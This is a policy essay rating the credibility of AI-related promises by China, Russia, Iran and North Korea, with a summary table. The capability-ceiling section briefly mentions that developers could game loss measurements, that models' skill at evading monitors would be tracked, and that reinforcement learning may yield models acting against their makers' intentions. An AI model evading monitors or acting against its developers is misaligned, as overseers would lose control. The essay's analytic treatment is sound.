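A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. GCSP notes that Chinese organisations have published such frameworks, including one by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia that requires tests for extreme risks before release. A company that wants foreign customers and good relations with regulators has reason to publish one, and anyone can see whether it has.

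It is harder to check whether a company follows its framework. If a company says that its model can't help with a pathogen, outsiders can repeat the test only if they have access to the model. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American developers mostly don't. An American laboratory can therefore download a strong Chinese model and check the reported results itself, but a Chinese laboratory could test an American model only through the company's own service, where safeguards stay in place.

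China's promise is likely credible for released models, but it is only partly credible for unreleased ones, because a company could omit its worst results or delay testing until it was already using the model internally. Russia could publish something similar about its domestic systems, but few outsiders would learn much from it. Iran and North Korea have no models for which such a framework would matter.

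### Guarding model weights and stealing them

A promise to protect one's own weights and a promise not to steal a rival's look similar but fare very differently on the tests.

A Chinese promise to set security standards against the theft of AI models is likely credible, because the standards would protect China's own industry. Developers with valuable secret models already want to keep thieves out, so the danger is mostly carelessness. Shah and Feldman (2026), for example, point out that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centres, where an intruder could plant a device near a neighbour's machines instead of hacking in from abroad. The promise would cover only secret models, and the other three states have few model weights worth stealing.

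A promise not to steal AI models fails nearly every test of credibility without inspection, because a copied model could save a rival years of work, the victim may never notice, and nobody can take the copy back. Companies already disagree about when learning from a competitor becomes theft. Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April 2026 that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of copying their models by distillation.

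In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the next year, although the decline had begun earlier, and by 2018 American officials were saying China had broken the agreement. The promise may have reduced the hacking for a year or two, while the threat of American sanctions was fresh. AI weights are worth far more than most trade secrets, so a similar promise about them would not be credible from any of the four states.

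### Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals

In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Both governments would be among the likely targets, so they have a common interest in doing this. A 2004 Security Council resolution also legally requires all states to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from such groups.

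Open models make safety commitments difficult for China. Publishing weights wins it customers and influence, but anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards. If China promised to hold back models above some level of danger, its companies would lose some of those benefits. Outsiders could detect a breach within days by testing the model, but thousands of people would already have copies. The promise is partly credible because China probably does not want to arm terrorists, but it may still misjudge a model or put its industry first.

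If Russia or Iran promised to stop non-state groups from misusing AI, the promise's credibility would depend on the group and the danger. It would be partly credible on biology, because neither state has much to gain from a pandemic started by such a group. It would not be credible on hacking. Iran arms groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, and Russia has long tolerated criminal hackers who attack other countries. Russian police arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang in January 2022 after American requests, but the cooperation ended within months of the invasion of Ukraine. The same promise from North Korea would mean very little, because its hackers work for the state.

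Screening DNA orders is a more practical way to block the same danger. A supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Members of an industry group in the United States, Europe and China already do this voluntarily. Governments also benefit, since a released pathogen could infect their own people, but suppliers have to pay for the checks and may lose customers who don't want to wait.

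Outsiders can test a DNA supplier without visiting it by placing an order. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The test orders worked, and they showed that screening was poor. If governments agreed to allow such orders, they could learn within weeks which of each other's companies were failing. However, the tests would show only how a company treats foreign customers, and it might still supply a military institute in its own country without asking any questions.

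China's promise to require suppliers to screen orders would be partly credible now and likely credible once regular test orders were under way. The same promise from Russia or Iran would be partly credible, because sanctions make test purchases awkward. North Korea's suppliers, if it has any, don't sell abroad, so nobody could test them.

### Biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure

A promise not to use AI for work on biological weapons would add almost nothing to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans the weapons however a state designs them. It would also be harder to check, because designing a pathogen on a computer leaves even less evidence than growing one. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks such a pledge would need the support of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, which he finds unlikely for now. He would rather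 add to existing treaties than write a separate AI agreement.

Lewis also argues that AI does not change the main reason states avoid using biological weapons, which is that they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. That is a good reason to expect states not to use them, but a weaker reason to expect states not to develop them, as the Soviet programme showed. The promise rates as not credible for any of the four states, for Russia and North Korea because of their compliance records, and for China and Iran because nobody would know if they broke it.

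Promises not to attack power grids, hospitals and water supplies have a longer history. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed its report by consensus. That December hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia's military cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians. In 2017 North Korean malware disabled computers in British hospitals. In 2023 hackers tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over equipment at a small American water utility. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing for a future conflict. The United States and Israel are also widely believed to have written Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges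 before its discovery in 2010.

Limiting the promise to "AI-enabled" attacks would weaken it, because a victim can often work out who attacked it after weeks or months, but can seldom tell whether the attackers used AI to write their code. The temptation to break the promise is also greatest in a war, when the victim has little left to withhold in return. The promise is not credible for any of the four states. A narrower promise to leave nuclear command systems alone might be more credible for China and Russia, since both have reason to avoid an intrusion that could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

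### A ceiling on training or capability

A limit on how powerful AI systems may become would address the largest dangers, and in late 2026 the idea gained support from companies that would have to obey it. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

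As a yardstick, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model reads a passage of N words and, before each one, states the probability of every possible next word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

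Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

- Loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first.
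- It is easy to game. A developer can change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able, at almost no cost.
- A cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions.

Even an honestly observed cap would leave a lot of room for progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly published models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). He is not sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' secret models.

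Perplexity would work worse as a measure between rival governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the text a developer uses and how it divides that text into units, which makes them hard to compare between companies. Developers rarely release the raw model on which they measure loss, so the United States and China would each have to accept whatever numbers the other's companies reported. Kaplan would also track a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the labs to confirm the figures. These measures are harder to fake, but they require the kind of access that rival states refuse each other.

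A ceiling on computing power would at least limit something physical. GCSP reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese standard both use roughly 10²⁶ operations to mark the most advanced systems, and suggests a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as an international reference. McCandlish's disclosure weakens the case for that number, since most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it. A ceiling low enough to constrain developers would apply to training runs that satellites can miss. Negotiators would also argue over where to set the ceiling. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

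Technical checks might one day confirm a limit without exposing much else, but they are not ready. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes laboratory measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia chip, which may show whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device on a data centre's network cables that would record the traffic so that both sides could verify it later. Programs that classify a data centre's work from its power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool them. All these methods still put equipment inside the other side's data centre, so they would reduce the intrusion without removing it. *Recent work on AI workload verification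 & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for doing the technical work before politicians want it. There is some interest on both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by American, Chinese and other researchers, explores what the two countries could check together.

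Without inspection, neither a Chinese nor an American promise to respect a ceiling on training runs is credible for now. Each side believes it would gain enormously by getting ahead, and each could hide a run above the ceiling. Schelling's advice to promise something observable suggests limiting the number or size of very large data centres instead. Satellites could check such a limit well, but it would restrict ordinary commercial services as much as dangerous training, and a country could still cheat by spreading its work across smaller sites. Russia, Iran and North Korea can't yet train at the frontier, so their promises would be credible but wouldn't change what they do.

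### The ratings together

| Commitment | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Likely credible | Likely credible | Partly credible | Partly credible |
| Prompt notice of serious incidents | Partly credible | Partly credible | Partly credible | Not credible |
| Human control over nuclear use | Likely credible | Partly credible | No nuclear weapons | Not credible |
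| Published frameworks and test results | Likely credible for released models, partly for others | Little to publish | Nothing to publish | Nothing to publish |
| Guarding its own model weights | Likely credible | Little to guard | Little to guard | Little to guard |
| Not stealing others' weights | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible |
| Denying dangerous abilities to non-state groups | Partly credible | Partly credible on biology only | Partly credible on biology only | Not credible |
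| Screening DNA orders | Partly credible, likely with test orders | Partly credible | Partly credible | Not credible |
| No AI-assisted work on biological weapons | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible |
| No AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible |
| Ceiling on training or capability | Not credible | Can't yet break it | Can't yet break it | Can't yet break it |

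A sceptic could object that the promises governments can believe are the ones that matter least. China will keep a telephone line open and publish safety documents, but nobody can rely on it to stop training stronger models or to stay out of the American power grid. Downs and colleagues' doubt about high compliance rates applies here, because the four tests favour promises that require little. Governments might then sign the easy promises, announce a success and put off the hard ones.

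The objection is right about the ceiling on training. Nothing in the "likely credible" group would slow a race to build superhuman AI, which some people see as the main danger. The nuclear pledge is harder to judge. A failure could kill millions, but if Chinese and American leaders would have kept humans in charge anyway, the pledge has prevented nothing so far. It would matter later, if generals ask for faster, more automatic systems and a president can cite the pledge as a reason to refuse.

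The objection applies least to DNA screening. It makes companies spend money and turn away customers, and many companies evidently screen poorly at present. Screening could also stop someone from building a pathogen that an AI model had helped design. Foreign governments could check much of it by placing test orders by post.
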